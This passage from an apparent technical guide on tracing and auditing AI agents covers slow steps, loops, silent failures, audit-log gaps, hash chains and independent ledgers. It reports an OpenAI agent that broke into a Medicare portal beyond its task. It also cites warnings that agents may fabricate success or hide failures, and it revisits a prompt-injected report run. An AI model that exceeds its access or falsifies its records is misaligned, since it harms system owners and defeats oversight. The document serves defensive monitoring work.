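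*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, describes thefts that lasted from about 8 August to at least 18 August. In one sequence, the attackers queried Salesforce for the number of accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. The advisory also reproduces a query for the details of 20 active users, sorted by most recent sign-in, and another for up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards the attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. The count queries, a form of enumeration, return almost no data, so an alarm based only on volume would miss them, but noticing them could have alerted a company before the large reads.

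The tokens were valid, so they passed Salesforce's permission checks, but the way the attackers used them could look unusual. Larsen and colleagues list the network addresses involved, many of them exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They also list the names the attackers' programs reported, such as `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`. A program can be set to report any name, so a more careful attacker could have copied Drift's.

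These names suggest that the attackers queried Salesforce with their own software. If so, Drift's traces would not include those queries, but Salesforce's log would list them under the Drift connection. A company that compared the two records would have found queries in Salesforce's log with no match in Drift's traces. To make that comparison, the company would need access to Drift's traces, which a customer of an outside product may not have.

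The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained. In their advisory, Larsen and colleagues told customers to check three kinds of Salesforce record: event logs for the Drift connection's user, sign-in activity from the Drift application, and `UniqueQuery` events, which record the queries. These records could show what the attackers took. Larsen and colleagues do not say which record first revealed the theft.

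On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. Google's researchers later found that the attackers had also used tokens for a separate email connection to read mail from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. A customer who checked only Salesforce's logs would have missed that access, so a search for unusual access has to cover every service where a stolen credential might work.

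### The breach of a Medicare data portal

In the second case, an agent broke in without being told to. On 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was in internal training and evaluation without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement reported by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

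Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. Between about four and five in the morning, it turned to Services Australia's portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

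Outsiders initially disputed whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no sign-in, so the agent might simply have gone there. Three days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government sites in ways they were not authorised to, and described commands run on the server and internal files retrieved from it. An open address could explain how the agent reached the server, but it would not authorise those actions.

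OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed earlier activity for other affected organisations. Information Age describes a search of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The evidence had existed since June, but no check had brought it to the attention of anyone who acted on it.

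It is less clear what the portal's own logs showed. According to Information Age's timeline, Services Australia began to investigate only after OpenAI's email, which arrived on 10 September and went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September with help from its penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking systems. Martin reported that neither side had released the agent's activity logs at the time of the dispute.

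Without those logs, outsiders cannot resolve a contradiction about what the agent took. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The review may have progressed in between, or the two texts may use "credentials" differently. Both say OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records.

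The task's purpose would have been a stronger signal here than timing, because training runs can take place at any hour. An agent asked for published statistics does not need to read a server's source code or write files to it. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, quote OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. OpenAI also cut off live internet access in these research environments and now serves web pages from stored copies.

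The same review found two cases where a valid credential was poor evidence of permission. A public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales gives every visitor's browser credentials for requesting data. An OpenAI model used the tool's interface and received configuration details and operational logs along with the public data. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system and used it to retrieve survey totals. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. In both cases, the receiving system could have logged a successful request with an accepted credential, so an investigator would need the owner's access policy to decide whether anything was wrong.

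Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says AI developers can best see how their models behave, and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of such incidents within a set time. The Medicare agent used no account, so the portal's log could at most have held a network address, a time and the commands it sent. The agent's identity and the question about skin medicines were in OpenAI's records, which Services Australia could not connect to the portal's log until OpenAI contacted it.

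## Finding slow steps, loops and failures

Most of the odd runs a security team finds in its traces will be slow or faulty, not hijacked. Engineers can explain these runs with their usual methods, somewhat adapted for agents.

### Which steps set the total time

A span's elapsed time is its end minus its start. This includes any time spent waiting for child spans, so the coordinator's span in the supplier report lasts 20 seconds even though the coordinator mostly waits for model calls and other agents. A span's own time leaves out every moment when at least one child was running:

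own time = elapsed time − time covered by child spans.

A span's own time is its duration minus the time covered by its child spans, with overlapping time counted only once. The coordinator's five child spans together cover its whole 20 seconds, so its own time is zero, and an engineer has to look for the delay in the spans below it. Subtracting each child's duration separately would give −5 seconds, because the five durations add up to 25 seconds.

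Own time does not show whether a faster step would make the run faster. That depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the total time as

*T* = maxₚ Σ *t*(*o*),

where *p* is any chain from the first step to the last, and the sum adds the durations *t*(*o*) of the steps *o* in that chain. The supplier report has two such chains.

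| Chain | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Through the data agent | Planning 3 s, choice of query 2 s, database query 7 s, PDF 2 s, email 1 s, closing call 5 s | 20 s |
| Through the template agent | Planning 3 s, layout 5 s, PDF 2 s, email 1 s, closing call 5 s | 16 s |

The two chains overlap, which is why the run fits 25 seconds of model and tool steps into 20. If the database query takes *q* seconds, the run takes

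*T*(*q*) = 11 + max(2 + *q*, 5).

Halving the query from 7 to 3.5 seconds shortens the run by 3.5 seconds, to 16.5. Removing the query saves only 4 seconds, because the chain through the template agent still takes 16. Removing the closing model call would save its full 5 seconds, because both chains include it. Speeding up the layout would not shorten the run.

Every step adds to the company's costs, even if it is not on the critical path. A cheaper model for the template agent would lower the bill without shortening the wait.

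The span tree does not show that the PDF needed the layout, so a tool without span links has to estimate the critical path. It can work backwards from the end, each time choosing the step that finished last before the next one began. This works for the supplier report, where the delivery agent starts just as the data agent finishes, but it would give the wrong path if the delivery agent had been waiting for something outside the trace, such as a free place in a queue.

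### Normal variation and unusual delays

One slow run is weak evidence of a problem. In *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues (2025) tested a calculator built from agents on 50 arithmetic problems, running each problem five times. For identical inputs, the standard deviation of the run time averaged about 45 percent of the mean, and the number of model calls varied just as much. The system used GPT-4o, so newer models may vary less.

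If the supplier report varied this much, its standard deviation would be 9 seconds, and a saving of 3.5 seconds would be hard to detect. With *n* runs before a change and *n* after, the standard error of the difference is 9√(2/*n*) seconds. An engineer would need about 53 runs before and 53 after for 3.5 seconds to be twice the standard error. Comparing only the database spans should take fewer runs, because those spans exclude the variation in the model calls.

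The slow component also differs between applications. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten applications and found that tools and other non-model components dominated the run time in five. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70 percent of its time in the desktop environment, and one that ran machine-learning experiments spent 90 percent on the experiments. A faster model would help neither very much. Within a single run of a coding agent, some model calls took up to 30 times as long as others, depending mainly on how much text the model had to read and write. A fixed limit on call duration would therefore raise alarms about long but normal replies.

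In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) deliberately delayed steps in two multi-agent systems to find out how far a delay spreads. Their tool, llmmas-otel, records OpenTelemetry traces and can delay, drop or corrupt messages, tool calls and model calls. One system was a planner agent paired with a coder agent. The other was ChatDev, in which agents with different roles design, write and test software through conversation. The researchers gave the systems 30 programming tasks and ran each task five times under each condition. They delayed either the first model call of the planning phase or a message between agents by one second, then divided the extra run time by the delay.

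| System | Delayed step | Mean extra time per second of delay | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | Model call | 1.05 s | 1.04 s |
| Planner and coder | Message between agents | 1.30 s | 1.39 s |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 s | 13.9 s |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 s | 6.6 s |

Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the ChatDev results to delays that cascade through later steps. A delay could do this by triggering a timeout and a retry, but a one-second pause does not change the text that the next agent reads, and ChatDev's conversations can vary in length without any fault. The large gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the average. The study reports no comparison between two sets of undisturbed runs, which would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

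### Repeated calls and rising token use

An agent in a loop keeps doing work that brings it no closer to finishing. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a definition that a program can check. Let *x*ₜ be the tool call at step *t*, with its arguments, together with the result. Step *t* is a repeat if

*x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*.

A company that does not want to store the text can run this check on hashes of the arguments and results. The rule has errors in both directions. An agent that checks twice whether a job has finished and gets the answer "still running" both times counts as looping, while one that rewords a failing search each time does not. *CARE-PO* (2026) uses a looser test for the second case. It compares the sets of words *A* and *B* in two calls by their overlap,

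|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

and counts a call as a near-duplicate of an earlier one if the tool is the same, the arguments overlap by at least 0.8 and the results by at least 0.9.

Loops are common in small models. On a benchmark of tasks with many tool calls, Chen and colleagues found at least one repeat in 29 percent of runs by Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model. The share rose to 57.3 percent when the agent periodically replaced its older history with a summary, as agents often do to save space. To test whether missing history was the cause, the researchers took 300 points in these runs and either kept or removed the record of the latest call. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3 percent of trials with the record and 48.8 percent without it. An engineer who finds a loop should therefore check whether the agent's software had just shortened its history.

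Across six models, 59.5 percent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one. Hard tasks could lead to both loops and failures, so this does not prove that loops cause failure. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats, loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent of runs, but the success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The main benefit for this model was a drop from 15 steps per task to fewer than 5. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

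Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight, their tool for matching model traffic to system activity, to find a research agent stuck in a loop. The agent called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. AgentSight flagged the unusual use of resources, and a second language model traced it to the tool error that the agent was ignoring.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If the data agent, its MCP client and the MCP server all try a failing query up to three times, one request can reach the database 3³ = 27 times. When many runs do this at once, the repeated calls keep an overloaded service from recovering, which is called a retry storm. A trace shows the agent's retries as a row of spans with the same tool and error type. But if a library retries inside a single span, the trace contains only one long call,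 and an engineer has to count the attempts in the database's log.

Each step in a loop also uses more tokens than the last, because the history grows. Token counts alone exaggerate the cost, since providers usually charge less for input they have stored from an earlier call. In the measurements by Chang and colleagues, stored input made up as much as 99 percent of the input in Claude Code but 1 percent or less in a research agent that kept rearranging its context. A cost alarm should therefore count stored and new input separately.

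Some repetition is visible only across runs, because each run can look efficient by itself. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 queries in a live search application and found that 27 percent of distinct queries recurred and accounted for 67.3 percent of all search calls. Reusing earlier results removed 35.2 percent of the redundant calls and cut total search time by 19.3 percent.

### Waiting on shared files

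Agents that work in parallel can also delay each other. In another AgentSight case, six coding agents worked on one software repository and produced 3,153 merged events. The agent that wrote the user interface and the one that ran the tests sometimes had to wait for other steps, and they retried many times because another agent had locked a file.

An ordinary trace might record a wait for a lock as a slow file operation. To recognise the wait, an engineer needs a separate span for it, or a system-call record showing that one process held the lock while another tried to acquire it. The critical path then runs through the agent that held the lock, even if the two agents never exchanged a message.

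Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles could save time and tokens, but they did not change the roles and run the team again. They also did not measure a speed-up after fixing the search loop. Both cases show that the tool can find a cause of wasted time, but they do not show how much time a fix would save.

### Failures without an error message

An agent can skip part of its task and still finish with a polite, fluent reply. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried to find such failures from 16 features of OpenTelemetry traces, including token counts, durations and the number of steps. They used traces from a stock-market assistant with 3 agents and a research assistant with 9. XGBoost, which learned from labelled examples, classified 98.0 percent of the stock-market traces and 94.8 percent of the research traces correctly.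 SVDD, which learned only from normal runs, reached 96.5 and 89.6 percent.

These scores are less impressive than they look. About 62 percent of the stock-market traces were abnormal, so a program that called every trace abnormal would have been right 62 percent of the time. The researchers also labelled a run abnormal if it called any agent or tool more than once. They gave the detectors the total number of steps and the number of different steps, so a detector could find many of these runs by comparing the two numbers. Another large group of abnormal runs had an error status in the trace, so they were not silent failures. Most of the abnormal runs that both methods missed were short and took a wrong path without a repeat or an error. Such runs are the hardest to find in practice.

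*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used a stricter definition of success. The agents handled airline and retail customers, and a run succeeded only if the database ended in the right state. A detector that only counted steps had an AUROC of 0.716. One that compared the model's internal activations with those from successful runs reached 0.787, but a company that uses a hosted model usually cannot read its activations. A language model asked to judge the runs called 99 percent of them failures.

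Even the better detector would produce mostly false alarms. With its threshold set to flag 10 percent of successful runs, 25 percent of the runs it flagged would be actual failures if one run in 20 failed, and 6 percent if one in 100 did. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

### Finding an injected fault

In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues published AgentChaosBench, a benchmark of faults whose type and location they knew. They ran five applications, including a database assistant and a book writer, on five inputs each. They ran each input once normally and once with each of ten injected faults, which produced 25 normal and 250 faulty traces. Five language models then read the traces, without any sign of the injection, and ranked the possible faults.

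The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8 percent of the faulty traces, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. It named the right component in 31 percent of cases, and both the fault and the component in 22 percent. The table shows how often two of the models included the right fault among their top three, out of 25 traces for each fault. Random guessing would do so in about 7 of the 25.

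| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| A request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| A tool responds 15 seconds late | 9 | 11 |
| Another agent responds 15 seconds late | 13 | 7 |
| An agent repeats the same tool call | 6 | 2 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| An oversized response fills the model's context | 1 | 0 |
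| A tool's result has been altered | 5 | 4 |
| A safety check approves a forbidden request | 1 | 1 |

The models detected faults that left an error message and missed most of the others. They did poorly on repeated calls even though the input listed how many times each identical call occurred. A rule that flags three or more identical calls would find all 25 of these faults, because the researchers had checked that every such trace contained at least three. They left rule-based detectors for later work, so we don't know how many false alarms the rule would raise. One book-writing run contained 1,591 identical queue checks that were unrelated to a repeated-call fault.

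Giving Qwen3-14B a normal run of the same input raised its top-three rate by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 for slow tools, since the model could compare sizes and durations. The normal run did not help with the safety check, because an approval looks the same whether or not it is justified. A company rarely has a normal run of exactly the same input, so it would have to use similar runs, which vary more.

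DeepSeek-v4-pro was slightly worse at naming the fault when given full traces than when given a summary with one line per span. The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens, and processing them cost $16.45, compared with $1.91 for the summaries. When the researchers repeated a test with this model, its first choice changed in 48 percent of cases, so an engineer should not rely on a single answer.

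### Naming the agent and step at fault

The step that looks worst may only be a consequence of an earlier mistake. Researchers therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for finding this error, Who&When, with failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. Simple rules identify the step about as often. According to Naagarajan and Streif's figures, always choosing the first step is right for 16 percent of runs from automatically generated systems, and always choosing the last step is right for about 12 percent of runs from hand-built systems.

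Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe one reason for the low scores. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts looked more suspicious than the click. Their method gives each step *i* a score *S*ᵢ for how unusual it is, then adds a share of the scores of later steps that relied on it:

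*S*ᵢ′ = *S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ,

where *B*ᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention a language model pays to step *i* when it reads them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The attacked supplier report has the same structure. The coordinator made the decisive error when it accepted the document's hidden instructions as part of the manager's request. The payroll query and the outside email look most suspicious, but they came later.

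*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw a graph of which steps used the results of which others, then follow each suspected mistake forwards and backwards. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the mistake. It has the best current result on Who&When, identifying the right agent in 72.3 percent of the 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7 percent.

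| Test set | Failed runs | Exact step named | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, in 2025 | 184 | 14.2% | Best original method |
| Who&When, in 2026 | 184 | 52.7% | DeFA |
| Who&When Pro, sample of text runs | 300 | 80.3% | DeFA |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 23.6% | CoLFA |

The score on Who&When Pro is higher partly because that benchmark is easier. Its creators inserted the errors on purpose, and a model that simply read the whole run and named a step was right 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent on the original Who&When. LongRCA is harder because its runs average 156 steps. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) select the steps that contributed to the final answer by following hand-overs and repeated content backwards. On Who&When, their method named the exact step in 46.7 percent of runs, a higher share than any of the ten older methods they tested in the same way. They did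 not test DeFA, and the two papers used different models, so the 46.7 and 52.7 percent figures cannot be compared directly.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of them. In most of the others the agent gave up, and the benchmark by convention marked the point where it gave up as the decisive step. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the paper also reports what such a rule would score.

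All these methods also start from a run that somebody already knows has failed. The attacked supplier report run ends with the report sent successfully, so nobody would apply these methods to it until a person or another detector had detected the attack.

### Telling a bug from an overload or an attack

Performance problems and attacks can look the same in a trace. If the altered conversion program described earlier sends each document to an outside server before it returns the PDF, the `generate_pdf` span will take longer than usual. An engineer investigating the delay might discover the theft. Security flaws can also pass ordinary quality checks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from coding agents and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but did not meet its security requirements.

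A loop is especially ambiguous because it may come from a bug, an overloaded service, or an attacker who wants to use up the company's budget, possibly by exploiting an existing bug. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. In one project, the program added each of the model's replies to the history and called the model again whenever a reply requested another web search, so only the model could end the loop. Hou and colleagues point out that an outsider could keep such a loop going with a crafted request or document, without touching the code.

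The trace shows that the calls repeated, but an investigator needs other evidence to find out why.

| Evidence | Suggests a bug | Suggests an overload | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | After a change to the code, prompt or model | When traffic rose | When a certain user or document arrived |
| Who is affected | Anyone with a similar task | Many unrelated agents that use one service | One account, or everyone who opens the same document |
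| Error returned | Invalid arguments, or none | Timeout or too many requests | Any, or none |
| The service's own metrics | Normal load before the loop | High load before the loop | Normal load before the loop |
| Replay in an isolated copy | Loops again with harmless input | Stops when the service has spare capacity | Stops when the suspect text is removed |

Replay gives the most direct evidence, but one attempt is not enough because an agent's behavior varies so much between runs. If the loop returns in nine of ten replays with the suspect document and in none of ten without it, the document is very probably the trigger. This does not prove that anyone intended to cause the loop, since a supplier's document might contain a broken link that the agent keeps trying to open. To judge intent, the investigator would have to read the document and find out who wrote it.

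A company should stop the loop without waiting for this diagnosis. Common agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, and a spending limit works whatever the cause. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave such limits out or put them where they do not cover the repeated calls. When a limit ends a run, the trace should include a span recording which limit it was. Otherwise, a run that the software cut off can look like one in which the agent stopped on its own before finishing.

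## What traces cannot show, and how they can be altered or exposed

A trace can mislead an investigator because an entry is missing, because an entry is false, or because no entry could answer the question. These problems have different remedies. For example, secure storage protects entries from later changes, but it can't supply an entry that the software never wrote.

### Missing entries

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to summarise a file, the company's audit log should show that Copilot opened the file. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes omitted this. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that an employee could cause the gap by asking Copilot not to link to the file. Copilot still gave the summary, but the log contained no record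 of the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way. Korman found the gap by accident, so ordinary requests probably caused it too.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which promised a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but not "critical", so it did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. On 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that Michael Bargury had presented the same gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the repaired version with a similar request and found that the log listed the files Copilot had read. However, a company investigating a leak from before the fix still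 has an incomplete log.

The value of an empty log as evidence depends on how reliably the log records the kind of access in question. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a probability *p* that an employee read a file through Copilot, and the log records such reads with probability *c*. If the log has no entry, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

With *p* at 10 percent and *c* at 99 percent, the result is about 0.1 percent, which nearly clears the employee. But an employee who knew the trick could reduce *c* to zero, leaving the probability at 10 percent. A high average recording rate is weak protection if an intruder can choose a kind of access that the log misses.

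Changes to the logging itself can also go unrecorded. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a problem with Microsoft's tool for building agents. In late August and September 2025, four kinds of administrative change produced no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged:

- removing an agent's sign-in requirement
- switching off the recording of its conversations
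- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

An attacker with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off the recording, published the agent and then questioned it anonymously from outside. The company's logs would have contained neither the changes nor the conversations.

Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November Datadog Security Labs found that two were missing again. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A successful test therefore shows only that the log worked on the day of the test. A company can repeat Datadog's method by changing these settings on a harmless test agent, waiting a day for delayed entries, and checking that each change appears in the log.

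Sometimes the log has an entry but the investigator cannot see the relevant part. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes records in Microsoft's compliance software that show the user, the time, the application and the files, but no prompt. Either the company never captured the text, or the investigator lacks a separate permission to read it. Trace viewers can also hide steps. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a summary line such as "Analyze data" may conceal a chain of tools. If the chain crosses several agents, each agent's expanded view may contain only part of it, so an investigator should search the underlying spans rather than rely on the display.

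Traces can also miss effects below the application layer and events left out by sampling. Wong and Chen require their tool to mark periods and places it could not observe as gaps in the record, not as evidence that nothing happened there.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Someone who can write to a log may edit or delete entries after an attack. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable, because even a small edit to a text normally changes its hash. In the chain described by Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, the hash of entry *i* is

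*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry's text, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, ‖ means that the two are joined, and *H* is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. The example below uses invented two-character hashes, while real ones usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data agent read the payroll table | `00` | `7c` |
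| 2 | The delivery agent made a PDF | `7c` | `e1` |
| 3 | The delivery agent emailed the PDF to an outside address | `e1` | `4a` |

An auditor's program checks the log by recomputing every hash from the beginning. Suppose an intruder changes "payroll" to "supplier" in entry 1. The new text gives a different hash, say `b8`, which does not match the stored `7c`. The intruder could replace `7c` with `b8`, but the hash of entry 2 depends on `7c`, so the program would find a mismatch there. Replacing the hash of entry 2 would move the mismatch to entry 3.

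If the intruder deletes entry 2, the program combines entry 3 with the hash of entry 1, `7c`, and the result does not match `4a`. But if the intruder deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still match their hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents that design genomes, states the general rule that every opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Checking the hashes therefore cannot reveal that the newest entries are missing.

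An intruder with enough access could also edit entry 1 and recompute all three hashes. To detect this, or the deletion of entries from the end of the log, the auditor needs the newest hash and the number of entries to be stored somewhere the intruder cannot change them, such as another organisation's append-only store.

| Change | Chain alone | Chain with newest hash and count stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
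| Edit entry 1 and leave the hashes | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entry 2 and leave the hashes | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entry 3 | Missed | Detected |
| Edit entry 1 and recompute every hash | Missed | Detected |
| Write a false entry in the first place | Missed | Missed |

If the hash function requires a secret key, an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key cannot recompute the chain, though an administrator who has the key still can.

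Storing the newest hash elsewhere protects only the entries already written. If a system writes one entry a second and sends the hash to an outside store every hour, an intruder could remove up to 3,600 entries without causing a mismatch. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, suggests sending the hash after every privileged action in a high-risk system. A simulator could send it once, at the end of each mission.

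Entries can also disappear from the end of a log without an intruder. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool call may proceed. Before it answers, the service records its decision in a hash chain and waits until the database has written the record to disk. Shaw did 70 runs with 155,946 requests in total. Most runs included a deliberate fault, such as a crash, a frozen process or full storage, but the chain still contained every decision that a client received. Shaw then let the database confirm records before they reached the disk, and crashed the database once in each of five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, and every chain still passed its checks. Shaw could count the losses only because the clients had kept their own list of decisions.

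This protection limits speed because it has to wait for the disk. With it, one customer's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop. Different customers' chains do not wait for one another, and a faster machine would raise the limit. A service with many small customers might never reach that limit, but a single customer with thousands of busy agents could.

The protected chain also contained decisions on calls that may never have run. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client got no answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the two seconds that the agent's software would normally wait. If that software refuses a call when it gets no answer in time, the log contains a permission for a call that never ran. An auditor can't assume that every recorded permission led to a completed action.

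### False entries and a second record

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it, so it cannot show whether the entry was false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Hearsay* (2026) with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made its harness, the code that runs aider's tools and writes the record, falsify the record during each run. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

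Harnesses can also leave things out by design. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model had calls missing from their records. Those records contained no false entries and no sign of a gap.

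Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked language models and people to identify the altered copies. The model that best told them apart flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations to make them hard to notice, so these rates apply only to careful changes.

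The researchers' remedy was a second log, which they called a ledger, outside the harness's control. One part recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other recorded the processes that started and the files that changed. If *R* is the set of items in the harness's record and *L* the set in the ledger, then

*L* \ *R* = items that the harness left out,

*R* \ *L* = items that the harness added or changed,

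where *L* \ *R* means everything in *L* that is not in *R*. In practice each record format also needs a short list of exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately add.

This comparison exposed all 28 falsified aider runs. In a stricter test, the researchers set the rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or changed items raised no alarms on the 84 original records.

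They also tried to defeat their own method by asking a language model that knew the rules to add false statements that would pass. New text failed in all 65 attempts, but a genuine sentence copied to a second place passed in all 35, because the ledger did contain it. They closed this gap by letting each ledger item match only once. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the model traffic contained the same false result. The process log still contained the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, which exposed all 11 cases.

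Some changes would still go undetected. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has no copy of its text. The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. A customer can test part of that assumption by comparing the ledger's copies with the model provider's records. When the researchers did this for 708 model calls, every copy matched.

These results show why an agent should not have write access to its own record. A hijacked agent that can edit files could change its log or add a false entry, with a valid hash, recording that it had emailed the manager. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) warn that capable agents under pressure may fabricate success or suppress evidence of failure, and argue that the platform the agent runs on should keep the auditable trace. At a minimum, the agent's software should be able to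 send new entries but not change or delete old ones. Because the software could still send false entries, another component should record important actions independently. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

For the supplier report, the company's mail gateway is a good place for a second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent logs its emails, an authorization server logs each approval, and the mail gateway logs every delivery with a hash of the attachment. One email satisfies the policy because all three logs show the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat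 window and the gateway's log shows the delivery, but the authorization server has no record of an approval.

That second email disproves the firm's claim if the server's log is complete. To prove the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no email could bypass the gateway and must also match every delivery to an approval. Zhao shows why the agent's log alone cannot prove the claim. The agent could send only approved emails one month, then send an unapproved email the next month and leave it out of an otherwise identical log. Any rule based only on this log must give the same verdict for both months, so it cannot safely confirm the claim for either.

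A second record can also fail to settle a question. In another variation, the gateway shows four emails and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats the sender of the fourth email as unknown until another record identifies it. A company can avoid the problem by giving the agent a mail account that nobody else uses.

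### Questions a complete record leaves open

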